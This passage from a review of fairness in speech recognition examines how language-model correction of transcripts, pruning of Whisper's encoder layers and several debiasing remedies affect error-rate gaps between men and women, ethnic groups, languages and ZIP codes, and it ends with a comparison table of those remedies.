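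Using a language model to correct a finished transcript can widen a gap. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes a study of conversations between children and adults in which a language model's corrections to Whisper's output helped adults more. Another corrector nearly doubled the WER on disordered speech from a dataset outside its training data, because it changed words that were already right. Giving it the recogniser's confidence in each word prevented this. Neither study concerns gender, but both suggest that a corrector works best when the transcript is already good, which would favour whichever sex had fewer errors before correction.

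### What pruning does to the gap

Pruning removes whole layers from a large model so that it takes less computation to run. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* connected Whisper's encoder to a language model through a small projector, then removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, retraining the projector after each cut.

On Fair-Speech, removing 8 of the 32 layers of Whisper large-v2 raised the overall WER from 21.6% to 37.6%, and men's disadvantage grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points. Given the number of recordings by each sex, these figures imply that the WER rose from about 20% to 33% for women and from about 23% to 44% for men. The ratio of men's WER to women's also rose, from about 1.2 to 1.3. The first pruning step lowered the overall WER to 21.1%, so it would have looked harmless to a developer watching only that figure, but women's errors decreased slightly and men's did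 not.

The ethnic mix of Fair-Speech probably accounts for part of this growth, because pruning raised the WER of Black speakers from 27.2% to 51.0%, the largest increase in percentage points of any group. If men made three-quarters of the recordings by Black speakers, and men and women of the same ethnicity had equal error rates, the gender gap would still have grown from about 2.8 to 6.7 percentage points, half the increase the researchers measured.

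On Dutch speech from Common Voice, men also had more errors, but the ratio stayed near 1.3 as the overall WER rose from 12.7% to 19.4%, so pruning doesn't always widen the relative gap. The Fair-Speech system was a weak recogniser from the start because its projector was trained on only 100 hours of Common Voice. Each version also comes from a single training run.

The researchers then tried to repair the damage with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights in the language model. They report its effect by ethnicity. With eight layers removed, LoRA lowered WER from 26.5% to 22.2% for Asian speakers but only from 51.0% to 49.3% for Black speakers, so the gap between the two groups widened from 24.5 to 27.1 percentage points.

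### The remedies on the three questions

The table compares each remedy with the same system without it, except in the last row, which compares a larger model with a smaller one. Only three of the seven rows concern men and women.

| Remedy | Groups compared | Worse-served group | Other group | Group label needed in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal with contrastive training (Kim and colleagues) | Men and women | Worse: 8.0% to 8.5% | Worse: 5.3% to 5.7% | No |
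| Contrastive training on matched voices, α = 0.2 (ElGhazaly and colleagues) | Men and women, Fair-Speech | Better: 15.2% to 10.1%, but no more than with balanced real speech | Better: 7.1% to 5.6%, with the same reservation | No |
| CTC-DRO (Bartelds and colleagues) | Languages | Better in 14 of 14 tests | Average over all languages better in 13 of 14 | No |
| More speech from the worse-served group (Dheram and colleagues) | ZIP codes | 5% fewer errors | 1.6% more errors | No |
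| Group membership as an input (Dheram and colleagues) | ZIP codes | 10% fewer errors | 1.6% more errors | Yes |
| Cloned children's voices | Children only | Better with matching text, worse on ENNI with text from MyST | Main tests cover only children | No |
| Whisper medium instead of small (Ginjala and colleagues) | Men and women, Fair-Speech | Better: 15.3% to 10.5% | Better: 8.5% to 7.4% | No |
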